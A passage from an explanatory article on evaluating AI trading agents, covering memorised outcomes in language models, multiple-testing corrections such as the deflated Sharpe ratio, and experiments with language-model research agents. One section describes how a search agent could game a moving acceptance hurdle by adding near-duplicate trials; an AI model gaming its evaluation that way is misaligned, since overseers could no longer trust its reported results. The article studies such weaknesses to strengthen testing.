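Hiding the date therefore removes an important clue, but others can remain. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the rest of the identifying context accounted for 57% of the leakage. The knowledge also stays in the model. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes an investment system of 44 agents that hides identifying details and limits the agents to dated sources. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim do not claim that this eliminates leakage, and they present their results as an illustration, not a backtest.

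### Subtracting the memory

FinCAD, the subtraction method mentioned earlier, comes from Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*. It runs the model twice for each word of its answer. One run receives the financial data, and the other receives only the company, the date and a prompt designed to trigger the model's memory. Each run gives every possible next word a score, and FinCAD combines them as

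adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the data give "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1, while memory gives them 3 and 0. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 1 for "buy" and 2 for "sell", so the decision changes from "buy" to "sell". FinCAD sets α separately for each company and date, and subtracts more when the model is unusually confident about which way that company's share price moved after that date.

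The researchers tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon stock from 2010 to 2020. FinCAD lowered the final account value by an average of 45% for Qwen2.5-14B and 19% for Microsoft's Phi-4. In Qwen's Nvidia test, $100,000 grew to $1,089,000 without FinCAD and to $237,000 with it. On data from 2025, after both models' training cutoffs, α was usually zero and FinCAD hardly changed the results.

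A lower return does not prove that FinCAD removed only memory. Holding Nvidia would have produced $1,379,000, so anything that made the agent hold fewer shares would have reduced its profit. The choice of companies also involves hindsight, because all five had become giants by the time of the study. Holding Netflix, for example, turned $100,000 into about $4.1 million.

A second test avoids this problem by using a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The researchers ranked 11 models by their Sharpe ratios for 2010 to 2020 and compared this ranking with the one for 2025. Without correction, the average rank correlation was 0.78. FinCAD raised it to 0.85, while hiding names lowered it to 0.55 and an instruction to ignore later knowledge lowered it to 0.48. The improvement from FinCAD is small and disappeared when the researchers left out one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The method also needs access to the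 model's word scores, which many commercial services do not provide.

*Profit Mirage* proposes another remedy, FactFin, in which the language model writes trading code instead of choosing each trade. The system favors code whose decisions change when its inputs change. After such changes, 24% to 34% of FactFin's decisions stayed the same, compared with at least 64% for nine other systems. But FactFin optimizes this measure directly, and code that overreacted to noise would also score well on it. FactFin also earned more than the other nine systems on all six assets tested in the 12 months to June 2025, which is better evidence because that period came after GPT-4o's cutoff.

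### Models trained only on earlier text

A model trained only on text from before the test period cannot have memorized the outcome. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that one such model, ChronoGPT-Instruct, achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. The survey concludes that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was genuine. The true share could be higher because the restricted model may also have been less capable.

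Small size is the main limitation. Qian and colleagues tested 11 versions of such models, with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on their financial facts. All scored close to chance, both before and after their training cutoffs. These models may be free of leakage, but they show little of the knowledge a trading agent would need. Ang and colleagues note that point-in-time versions of the leading commercial models are generally unavailable. Pitinf-Large, with more than 500 billion parameters, is an exception, but it is proprietary.

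### Testing after the training cutoff

The remaining option is to test a standard model only on dates after its knowledge cutoff, but that cutoff can be hard to establish. Some developers don't publish one. Jia compared measured and official cutoffs for seven models. The measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the official one for five models, the same for one, and a month later for GPT-5.4-mini.

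The measured cutoff date also depends on the questions asked. In Qian and colleagues' test, Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge of exact figures fell to chance for periods after mid-2021, ten quarters before Meta's stated cutoff of December 2023. Jia tested the closely related Llama 3.1 70B on the direction of market movements and found that its recall lasted until the stated date. A developer who relied on the first measurement could start the backtest more than two years too early. The model also needs to run without web search, which Jia found switched on by default in several services in 2026.

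Starting the test after the cutoff leaves little data. Given the one-year standard error of about 1 mentioned earlier, a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is 1 needs about four years to reach two standard errors above zero. If the developer switches to a newer model in the meantime, the cutoff moves forward and the test has to start again.

Profit can fall after the cutoff even if the earlier profit did not come from memory. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a study in which language models' readings of news headlines predicted the next day's returns, but less well as more traders used such models. A model with no memory of past prices would have shown the same decline. Running fixed rules and point-in-time models over both periods, as Benhenda did, helps to separate the two causes.

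Another approach is to keep the two periods close together, so that the market has little time to change between them. Ang and colleagues describe a study by Koijen and Levy that adjusts an agent's prompts in the first half of a quarter and tests them on earnings announcements in the second half. Each company usually reports only once a quarter, though, so a single test provides at most one result per company.

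## Choosing the best of many backtests

Even a simulator with correct costs, realistic fills and no leakage overstates the profit of a strategy that a developer picked because it did best. In Smith and Winkler's example, the highest of three estimates averaged 0.85 although all three options had a true value of zero. Developers of trading agents often compare hundreds or thousands of versions, and the overstatement depends mainly on how many they compare and how long the backtest is.

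### The best of N worthless strategies

Suppose a developer tests 100 strategies on one year of data, each strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and their results are independent. Each estimated Sharpe ratio is then roughly a draw from a standard normal distribution, so it has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 2. The chance that at least one of the 100 estimates exceeds 2 is about 90%.

Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for the average score of the winner:

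E(N) ≈ 0.423 z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 z(1 − 1/(eN))

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and e is about 2.718. The weight 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, and 0.423 is one minus it. The formula comes from extreme-value theory, which shows that the highest of many normal draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. The average of a Gumbel distribution is above its most likely value by 0.577 times its scale, a measure of spread. Here the most likely value is about z(1 − 1/N), the level that one draw in N exceeds, and the scale is the distance from that value to z(1 − 1/(eN)). For 100 strategies the two levels are 2.33 and 2.68, so the best one averages 2.33 + 0.577 × 0.35 = 2.53.

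For 10 strategies the formula gives 1.57, and for 1,000 it gives 3.26. In every case the winner's expected ratio the following year is zero. Even a simple trading rule with seven on-off settings has 128 versions, and the best of 128 independent worthless strategies averages a ratio of 2.6.

### The minimum backtest length

Over y years the sampling error of an annual Sharpe ratio shrinks to 1/√y, so the winner averages E(N)/√y. Setting this equal to some ratio S and solving for y gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length:

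y = (E(N) / S)²

| Worthless strategies tried | Best ratio, 1 year | Best ratio, 4 years | Best ratio, 10 years | Years until the best averages 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 10.6 |

With five years of data, the best of 45 independent, worthless strategies has an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1 on average. With two years, it takes only about seven strategies to reach that average. A backtest of the minimum length for its number of trials isn't safe, because the best of 45 worthless strategies over five years scores above 1 in about 44% of searches. The calculation also assumes independent, normally distributed returns.

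Using more frequent prices does not reduce the sampling error of an annualized Sharpe ratio. If the true ratio is zero, that error depends on the number of years the data cover, so three months of five-minute prices leave as much error as three months of daily prices.

Bailey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a random walk of 1,000 daily prices, or about four years of data. They searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the day of purchase, the holding period, the stop-loss and the direction of the bet. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test, which assumes that only one version had been tried, put the chance that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1%.

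The strategy with the best backtest usually goes on to earn its true average return, which here is zero. Bailey and colleagues also describe cases where it does worse. If profits tend to return to a long-run level, a strategy that rose far above that level in the backtest will probably fall back afterwards. They conclude that good backtests predict bad results when advisers do not control for overfitting, but this holds only if profits revert.

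Bailey and colleagues also criticize held-out tests because they don't account for the number of trials. The criticism is fair if a developer looks at the held-out period more than once. If the developer chooses a strategy on other data and tests only that one, the result is unbiased however many trials came before, though it may be very noisy. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk for a strict version of this test. The two presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of data.

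### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected maximum into a test of a single reported result:

DSR = Φ( (S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃S + (g₄ − 1)S²/4) )

- S is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, usually per day, and T is the number of returns.
- S₀ is the hurdle, the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach on average. It equals √V × E(N), where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials.
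- g₃ is the skewness of the returns, which is negative if large losses are more common than large gains. g₄ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme returns are common.
- Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

The numerator measures how far the strategy beats the hurdle, and the denominator adjusts the sampling error for the skewness and kurtosis of the returns. At a daily ratio of 0.08, a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 20 raise the sampling error by about an eighth.

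An annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27 is equivalent to a daily ratio of 0.08. With 1,000 normally distributed daily returns and a single trial, the hurdle is zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.994. The deflated ratio falls to 0.83 if the strategy was the best of 10 independent trials, 0.50 if it was the best of 100, and 0.23 if it was the best of 1,000.

The result is closer to one minus a p-value than to the probability that the strategy has skill, which is how many users read it. A value of 0.50 means the strategy did as well as the luckiest of the worthless strategies usually does. The probability that the strategy has skill also depends on how common skill was among the strategies tried.

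Short tests make the hurdle very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had recorded 545 trials by the time it evaluated its main strategies on 139 test days. The hurdle was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of its strategies came near it. The study took V from the standard formula for sampling error because most of its trials were scored on measures other than the Sharpe ratio.

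Harvey and Liu (2013) proposed a related correction, which takes a "haircut" off the reported Sharpe ratio according to the number of tests.

### Correlated and missing trials

All these calculations depend on the number of independent trials, which is usually smaller than the number of backtests. Two moving-average rules that look back 50 and 51 days, for example, hold almost the same positions. If 100 worthless strategies have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the best of them averages √0.2 × 2.53 = 1.13, about the same as the best of five independent ones. The 8,800 versions of the monthly rule show the same effect. If they had been independent, the best would have averaged 1.9 over four years. The actual best was 1.27, which is typical of about 100 independent trials, although a single random walk gives only a rough indication.

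*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) estimates the number of independent trials from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the settings it tried. If a few eigenvalues account for most of the variation, the search explored only a few distinct ideas. A simpler approach is to count every trial as independent, which sets the hurdle too high. *VST* (2026) does this for 852 related portfolios, 47 of which cleared the hurdle. One lucky pattern can lift many similar portfolios at once, so these 47 are not separate successes.

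Undercounting trials is the more common error. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) lists eight results in its main table but corrects for 14,580 trials (2,916 combinations of settings times five random seeds). This count is deliberately cautious, since it includes combinations that nobody ran. Eight independent trials would set a one-year hurdle of 1.46, and 14,580 would set one of 3.95. Multiplying the count by about 1,800 therefore multiplies the hurdle by only 2.7, so a rough estimate of the number of trials is much better than none.

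If researchers kept no record of the trials they ran, no formula can recover them. *QuantCortex* (2026) has an incomplete record, so it reports margins of error that apply only to the strategies in the study and does not claim to correct for the search that produced them.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

The deflated Sharpe ratio compares a result with a theoretical distribution. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, use the trials' own returns instead. They estimate how often the winner on one half of the data falls below the median on the other half:

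1. Put the returns of all the trials in a table, with a column for each trial and a row for each day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks of equal length.
3. Form every possible selection of half the blocks. Sixteen blocks give 12,870 selections.
4. For each selection, find the trial with the highest Sharpe ratio and rank it against the others on the remaining blocks.
5. Count the share of selections in which the winner ranks below the median. This share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

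A small example uses four strategies and four blocks, with total profit in place of the Sharpe ratio.

| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| C | −1 | 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Winner's rank on the other blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 3rd |
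| 3 and 4 | D | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | A | 3rd |
| 2 and 4 | B | 3rd |
| 1 and 4 | A | 4th |
| 2 and 3 | B | 2nd |

The winner falls below the median in five of the six cases, so the estimated probability is 83%. Yet strategy B made money in every block and has the highest total, so it is a sensible choice on the full record. The estimate describes how reliable the choice would be with half the data, and a high value does not mean the developer's final pick is bad. Bailey and colleagues point out that a group of equally skilled strategies can also produce a high value, because none of them consistently beats the rest.

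If all the strategies are worthless, the winner's later rank is random, so the probability of overfitting is about 50%, not 100%. The procedure gave 55% for the monthly rule on a random walk. Bailey and colleagues then added a real effect by raising the returns on the first five trading days of each month. The best Sharpe ratio rose only from 1.27 to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%, so the procedure distinguished two backtests with similar Sharpe ratios. However, Bailey and colleagues also suggest rejecting any backtest with a probability above 5%, a threshold that would have rejected the real effect too.

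The method assumes the researcher includes every serious trial. Leaving out failures lowers the winner's relative rank and distorts the estimate, while adding hopeless strategies lifts the winner above the median and makes overfitting look less likely. The method also assumes the blocks are comparable, which is doubtful if profits depend strongly on earlier profits or if the market changes after the data end. Bailey and colleagues warn against choosing strategies by their probability of overfitting, because the search would then overfit that measure too.

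The method also doesn't detect simulator errors, which inflate the profit in every block. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) reports that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple trials and still have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs.

### Purging and embargo

The strategies in the procedure above are already fixed. If a developer instead trains a model on some blocks and tests it on others, training examples next to a test block can contain prices from that block.

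Suppose a model learns to predict the return over the next five days, and the test block runs from day 101 to day 120. Each example's label is the return the model should predict. The label for day 98 depends on the price on day 103, which is inside the test block. Purging removes every training example whose label overlaps in time with the labels in the test block. In this example, it removes days 96 to 100, and also days 121 to 125 because the label for day 120 runs to day 125.

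An embargo removes more days after the test block. The example for day 126 has a clean label, but a 20-day average among its inputs would still include prices from the test block. Prices and volatility are also similar on neighboring days. A ten-day embargo would also remove days 126 to 135.

A walk-forward test trains only on earlier data, so it needs only the gap before the test. Reinforcement learning has no fixed labels, but an agent's state often includes averages over past prices, and its rewards can depend on positions it opened days before. The developer therefore has to base the gap on the longest look-back and the longest holding period. Both rules handle only overlap in time. They cannot remove a centered average from the data or correct for the number of trials.

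### Where trials hide in reinforcement learning

A developer who reports one trained agent may have chosen it from thousands. If the developer tries ten sets of hyperparameters, such as learning rates and network sizes, with three different penalties for risk in the reward, and trains each combination with five random seeds, there are 150 training runs. Saving 20 checkpoints, or copies of the policy at different stages, from each run produces 3,000 policies, and testing them on two years of data gives 6,000 results. If no policy has any skill, the best of 6,000 independent one-year Sharpe ratios is 3.7 on average. The real figure is lower because successive checkpoints resemble each other, but counting the agent as a single trial would wrongly put it at zero.

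Some of these choices do not look like trials. In Abbade and Costa's experiment, one agent's test results peaked after ten passes through the data and then worsened. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have used the test period to select a checkpoint. Searches run by language models can add many more trials, so the program in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) records each one automatically.

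Running several seeds does not inflate a result if the developer reports their average. The inflation comes from reporting the best seed.

The probability of backtest overfitting is calculated from a table of returns. If an optimizer uses earlier results to guide its search, Bailey and colleagues advise including only the final outcome of each search as a column. For a trading agent, that means one column per completed training run. The returns also have to come from data that the agents did not train on. If the agents trained on all the blocks, both halves are training data, and the procedure won't detect what the agents memorized.

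The method sometimes hardly applies. *Learning the dynamics of technical trading strategies* (2019) studied an algorithm that combines many trading rules and adjusts their weights over time. The algorithm already included the different parameter settings, so there were no separate trials to compare.

### Overfitting within a single training run

A neural network can fit the noise in its price history in a single training run, even if the developer never compares versions. The formula for the expected maximum is then hard to apply, because N has no obvious value. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave an early measurement of this overfitting in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution*. They trained agents to sell an asset at a good price in an artificial market whose price was a random walk with a trend, and varied only the amount of price data. A higher reward means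 a lower trading cost.

| Amount of training data | Reward in training | Reward on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| 10,000 | 2.54 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.03 | 1.41 |

As the data shrank, the training reward more than doubled and the real reward fell by almost a quarter. With the smallest data set, the agent memorized when the price peaked and sold nearly everything at that moment.

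Their remedy was to make the agent base its decisions on a few predicted statistics, such as the future trend and volatility, instead of the full price history. With the smallest data set, this agent earned 2.16 in training and 1.96 on new data. They also tested the remedy on order books for 100 Chinese stocks, training on April to June 2022 and testing on August, which is a short test period. A negative trading cost here means the agent sold above the average price. An ordinary agent's cost rose from −0.95 basis points in training to 2.76 in the test. With the remedy, the cost was −4.65 in training and −4.58 in the test. The figures are averages over five seeds and the last 100 of 1,000 evaluations, so they don't depend on a lucky choice of checkpoint.

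### Rejecting overfitted cryptocurrency agents

Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, applied the probability of backtest overfitting to neural-network agents. The agents traded ten cryptocurrencies on five-minute prices and paid a 0.3% fee per trade. They were trained on 87 days of data, from February to April 2022, and tested on the following 58 days.

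The researchers cut the training period into five blocks and trained on every set of three, using the other two for validation, which gave ten splits. For each of three algorithms, PPO, TD3 and SAC, they tried 50 of 2,700 possible hyperparameter combinations and averaged each combination's validation returns over the ten splits. They then calculated the probability of overfitting from these averages and rejected any agent whose probability was 10% or more. They did the same for two agents trained with conventional forms of validation.

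| Agent | Probability of overfitting | Verdict | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, conventional cross-validation | 7.9% | accepted | −55.5% |
| PPO, new method | 8.0% | accepted | −35.0% |
| TD3, new method | 9.6% | accepted | −59.1% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | rejected | −49.4% |
| SAC, new method | 21.3% | rejected | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of all ten | – | – | −47.8% |

The table gives little support to Gort and colleagues' conclusion that the less overfitted agents earned higher returns. The agent with the lowest probability of overfitting lost more than one of the rejected agents did, and only one of the three accepted agents beat holding equal amounts of everything. The rank correlation between a low probability of overfitting and a high return is 0.5, and a random ordering of five agents would produce a correlation at least that high 22% of the time.

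The test window was also only 58 days long. It contained 16,704 price points, but the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio over that period is about 2.5. The market crashed twice in that time, so an agent could do relatively well just by holding more cash. All the agents sold everything when a volatility index passed 90.1. Gort and colleagues had set that threshold from the index's average during the same two crashes, which is look-ahead leakage. The simulator ignored slippage. Gort and colleagues say their cross-validation controls for leakage, but they describe no gap between neighboring blocks.

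The study still improved on common practice by measuring the effect of tuning at all. It describes an earlier system, FinRL-Podracer, that ranked agents with different hyperparameters and kept the one with the highest return. Several studies from 2026 instead count their trials. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* fixed its full list of settings before the test, and *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* corrected its later, exploratory strategies for all 1,620 trials it had made by then. With the same number of test days, going from 545 trials to 1,620 raises the hurdle by about a tenth. Counting trials takes little work and doesn't require a second market crash to test it, but it relies on researchers recording everything they tried.

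### What happened to real strategies

Data from after a strategy was finished can test its backtest without relying on simulations. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 trading algorithms that users had written on Quantopian, an online backtesting platform, each with at least six months of later data. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

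Noise accounts for much of that. Suppose the true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each one-year test has an error of 1, as in the earlier example. Without overfitting, two one-year tests of the same strategies would then have a correlation of 0.2, so the first would explain only 4% of the variation in the second. The other main result was that the more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. This is stronger evidence of overfitting, because noise alone would not produce that pattern. But users who tested most may have differed in other ways, such as by starting with worse ideas.

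Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) summarizes a study by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) of 215 "alternative beta" strategies, which are rule-based investment products sponsored by investment banks. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% from backtest to live trading, and the fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Overfitting would explain the difference, since more complex strategies have more settings to tune, but they may also trade more and lose more to costs that the backtest left out.

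Defenders of such strategies reply that the profits were real and that competitors took them. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tried to separate this explanation from overfitting by tracking 97 published predictors of stock returns. Compared with the original samples, returns were on average 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

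Overfitting should reduce returns as soon as the sample ends, whether or not other investors know about the predictor. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall in returns before publication as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, because some investors may have learned of the research early. They attribute the further fall after publication mainly to investors who traded on the results. For these predictors, competition seems to have mattered at least as much as overfitting. However, the predictors had passed academic review and many rested on decades of data, so they had probably been tuned less intensively than a typical trading agent.

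Competition cannot explain every decline. Bailey and colleagues' monthly rule came from random prices, so there was never a profit for anyone to take. Competition is also unlikely to explain why a private agent's profit vanishes as soon as its training data end, because nobody else has had time to copy it. A change in the market could still be the cause. A developer can check by comparing versions of the agent tuned by different amounts. A market change should hurt similar strategies about equally, while overfitting should hurt the most heavily tuned ones most.

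## Testing strategies that AI research agents find

Developers who tune a strategy by hand know roughly how many versions they have tried. A language-model research agent proposes a strategy and repeatedly revises it after reading the backtest, so it may try a hundred versions before a person sees any result.

Researchers rarely report how many strategies they tried. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Henry Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers on language models in trading, 75 of which tested a strategy. Only seven of the 75 corrected a result for the number of trials. Another 23 gave a count, but 13 of those counted random seeds rather than strategies. Zhang, who sells research software for this field, used language models to classify the papers.

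### A strategy that knew the next day's return

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Eray Gençay describes a research agent that cannot write code. The agent assembles strategies from a list of approved inputs, none of which contain future data, and a program records every backtest in a trial ledger. To find out whether statistical tests could replace the restriction on inputs, Gençay planted a strategy that used the next day's return.

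The experiment covered 453 large US companies, using data from 2017 to 2021 for the search and holding out data from 2022 to 2025. The planted strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the search data and 51.5 in the held-out data. Its deflated Sharpe ratio, which corrects for luck, was 1.00, the highest possible value. Neither this correction nor new data in the same simulator exposed the strategy, as with any simulator error.

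A ratio of 34.7 is plainly suspicious, and Gençay presents the strategy as a deliberately extreme case. *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak that arose by accident. The agent originally wrote its own code, and a second language model checked it for look-ahead leakage. One input divided the volume traded so far that day by the day's total volume. If 500,000 shares have traded by noon, a value of 0.5 reveals that another 500,000 will trade in the afternoon. The second model approved it because the input's description mentioned only past volume. The researchers became suspicious when the input predicted returns far better than comparable ones, and they found the error by hand. They then limited the agent to a fixed set of operations that read only past data, which works if people have programmed those operations correctly.

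### A search with 102 trials

Gençay then let OpenAI's GPT-4.1 propose 100 strategies. The final ledger contained 102 trials, including reference strategies. The best strategy traded against recent price movements, using a momentum indicator and trading volume.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, design data | Sharpe ratio, held-out data | Held-out return, four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's best | 1.69 | 0.18 | +4.7% |
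| Equal amounts of all shares | 1.15 | 0.60 | +40.8% |
| S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.67 | +51.5% |
| Random positions | 0.06 | −0.09 | −1.0% |

The best of the 102 trials had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against a hurdle of 1.21. Over five years, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.45, so the best trial was only 1.1 standard errors above the hurdle. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was therefore 0.86, below the 0.95 that Gençay required.

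The probability of backtest overfitting was only 0.01, but this is weak evidence that the strategy was a safe choice. Most of the other trials lost money, so a strategy could earn almost nothing and still rank above their median. The calculation also used only data from before 2022.

Gençay repeated the search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which tried 39 combinations of inputs, compared with 22 for GPT-4.1. Claude's best strategy had a ratio of 0.44 in the design data and −0.33 in the held-out data, where it lost 29%. The deflated ratio was 0.18 and the probability of overfitting was 0.51, so this time both measures showed signs of possible overfitting.

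Five shorter searches with GPT-4.1, of 18 trials each, are harder to interpret. All five ended with the same type of strategy, with deflated ratios of only 0.15 to 0.29. Yet their held-out ratios were 0.59 to 0.70, about the same as holding all the shares and much better than that of the strategy with a deflated ratio of 0.86. Three of the five strategies were nearly identical, so these are not five separate successes. The standard error over four years is also about 0.5, so chance could explain why the strategies with lower deflated ratios did better on held-out data.

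Two strategies passed Gençay's tests in a second experiment, which used 39 exchange-traded funds and held-out data from 2017 to 2025. Holding an S&P 500 fund had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85, and holding equal amounts of all the funds had one of 0.71, both with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. The Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23. Random positions made 23% over the nine years, so a held-out profit alone is weak evidence of skill. Both strategies that passed simply held assets while markets rose, so the experiment does not establish that the tests would recognize a good active strategy.

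### How many years a test needs

A strategy's Sharpe ratio lies about S√y standard errors above zero, where S is the annual ratio and y the number of years. Gençay uses this to estimate how much held-out data a moderately good strategy needs. If the true ratio is 0.6 and the target is two standard errors,

y = (2 / 0.6)² ≈ 11 years

Even after eleven years, the measured ratio has only a 50% chance of reaching the target of two standard errors. An 80% chance takes about 22 years. This problem mainly affects moderate strategies, since a strategy with a true ratio of 2 reaches two standard errors in one year. For example, the well-documented strategy of buying funds whose prices have been rising had a held-out ratio of 0.49 over the nine years. It earned 55% but failed the test because that ratio is only about 1.5 standard errors above zero.

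These figures are for one strategy and one test. Relying on the design data alone requires far more data. If the best of 102 independent trials has a measured Sharpe ratio of 0.6, it needs about 49 years of data to reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95. Reserving data for a single final test therefore takes much less data than correcting for a large search, but it still takes a lot, and a strategy often fails the test only because there was too little.

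### Correcting during the search

Researchers normally apply the deflated Sharpe ratio after a search has ended. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, recalculated its hurdle after every trial and accepted a strategy only if it cleared both the current hurdle and the final one. Of 37 searches with this rule, 36 ended with no accepted strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported one. In the held-out data, the confidence interval for every selected strategy contained zero, even for the one accepted under the rule.

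A rule that rejected everything would have done about as well, because Gençay never planted a strategy with a real advantage. The experiment does not measure how many good strategies the tested rule would miss. In three searches, stopping once the hurdle had stayed at or above the best result for three trials in a row limited the agent to eight or nine trials and cut the cost from $1.80 to about $0.10.

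The moving hurdle also created a new exploit, because an agent could lower it by adding mediocre copies of earlier strategies and so get its preferred strategy accepted. If an agent has run 100 trials and adds one with an exactly average result, the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios, which scales the hurdle, falls by 0.5%. The factor for the number of trials rises by only about 0.1%, so the hurdle drops. When Gençay inserted 30 near-average trials after the first 30 in recorded searches, the hurdle fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation limits the effect, and never letting the hurdle fall prevents it.

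There is little evidence that agents learn this trick by themselves. When GPT-4.1 could see the hurdle, 69% of its strategies were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it could not. Each figure is the median of only three searches.

Near-duplicates are common, so about 100 trials typically amounted to only six to eight independent series of returns. Gençay still counted every trial, a cautious choice that by one estimate raised the hurdle by 0.19 to 0.36. In the earlier GPT-4.1 search, a hurdle lower by 0.3 would have raised the best strategy's deflated ratio from 0.86 to about 0.96. The strategy would then have passed, even though it earned almost nothing in the held-out data.

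### Held-out data that opens once

A developer can also make the final test impossible to repeat. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program in which the language model submits each idea as a short structured description with a fixed vocabulary. The model writes no code, so it cannot alter the test. The program rejects duplicates and near-duplicates before they use up a trial, and its acceptance rules are fixed before the first result. To pass, a strategy must meet every rule: it must make money after both normal and higher costs, make enough trades, and stay profitable at the low end of a range estimated by resampling the weeks.

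At most three strategies go on to the validation data. The held-out data becomes available only after the program writes a permanent receipt, and a crash after that point still uses up the test.

In one campaign, the model proposed selling options on a Nasdaq-100 fund on Mondays and Tuesdays. The options expired the same day, and the seller kept a payment unless the fund fell too far. Profit per trade is a percentage of the most the seller could have to pay out.

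| Data | Period | Trades | Average profit | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | January 2024 to August 2025 | 221 | 5.69% | 2.94 |
| Validation | August 2025 to February 2026 | 43 | 4.82% | 3.34 |
| Held-out | February to August 2026 | 72 | 0.52% | 0.26 |

The strategy passed eight of the nine final rules, but the program rejected it because it lost money in one half of the held-out period. Its Sharpe ratio in validation was above 3, so a developer who had stopped there would have accepted it.

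The strategy may still have had some value despite the fall. Over half a year, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, and more if the strategy has rare large losses. A true ratio of 1.5 would be within 1.3 standard errors of both the validation and the held-out result. The single test showed that the earlier ratios were unreliable, but six months was too short to establish the true ratio.

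The one-use rule also lets a developer test a different strategy on the same six months, because the receipt marks the period as used only for the first strategy. A developer who remembers how the first one failed can avoid a similar failure in the next.

### What the fixed rules missed

Zhang lists several errors that passed the validation rules at first. One strategy, which used options to bet that the S&P 500 would rise overnight, passed every rule with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27. But 56% of its profit came from the general rise in the index, and the rest was not reliably above zero. Zhang now subtracts the market's movement before judging strategies of this kind.

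In another campaign, four of 232 simple rules for trading funds passed the discovery stage. Some of the four bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise. If opposite signals both make money, the profit comes from holding the funds in a rising market. The three rules that went on to validation all failed it.

A fixed rule prevents only the errors its designer foresaw. Of 138 hypotheses about hourly bitcoin contracts on the prediction market Kalshi, only one passed, and it used trading volume from the same period whose outcome it predicted. In other campaigns, Zhang assumed trading costs instead of measuring them, and used up one held-out test before checking the assumption.

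Two results from about two dozen campaigns passed. Shares with a high proportion of off-exchange trading tended to have lower returns afterwards, and shares that fell most on days of market-wide crashes tended to recover. The second result is weaker evidence because Zhang had registered the opposite hypothesis, that such price moves would continue.

Gençay and Zhang each worked alone and tested their own software. Gençay's agents used two language models, traded daily and relied mainly on price and volume data. Zhang's default model had only seven billion parameters. Their negative results apply to those limited searches, and agents with better data or a stronger model might find strategies that theirs could not.

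### Two systems that report success

Guo and colleagues' finished system, AQuA, has one part that changes the design of a neural network for trading US shares and another that looks for signals in cryptocurrency data. *EVOQUANTLAB* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest ideas and an evolutionary algorithm to combine and mutate them into trading formulas. The table gives each system's main held-out results. The fourth column shows the Sharpe ratio divided by its approximate standard error, with no correction for the search.

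| System and market | Held-out period | Sharpe ratio | Standard errors above zero | Trading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, US shares | 2021 to 2025 | 2.0 to 2.5 | 4.5 to 5.6 | 2 basis points |
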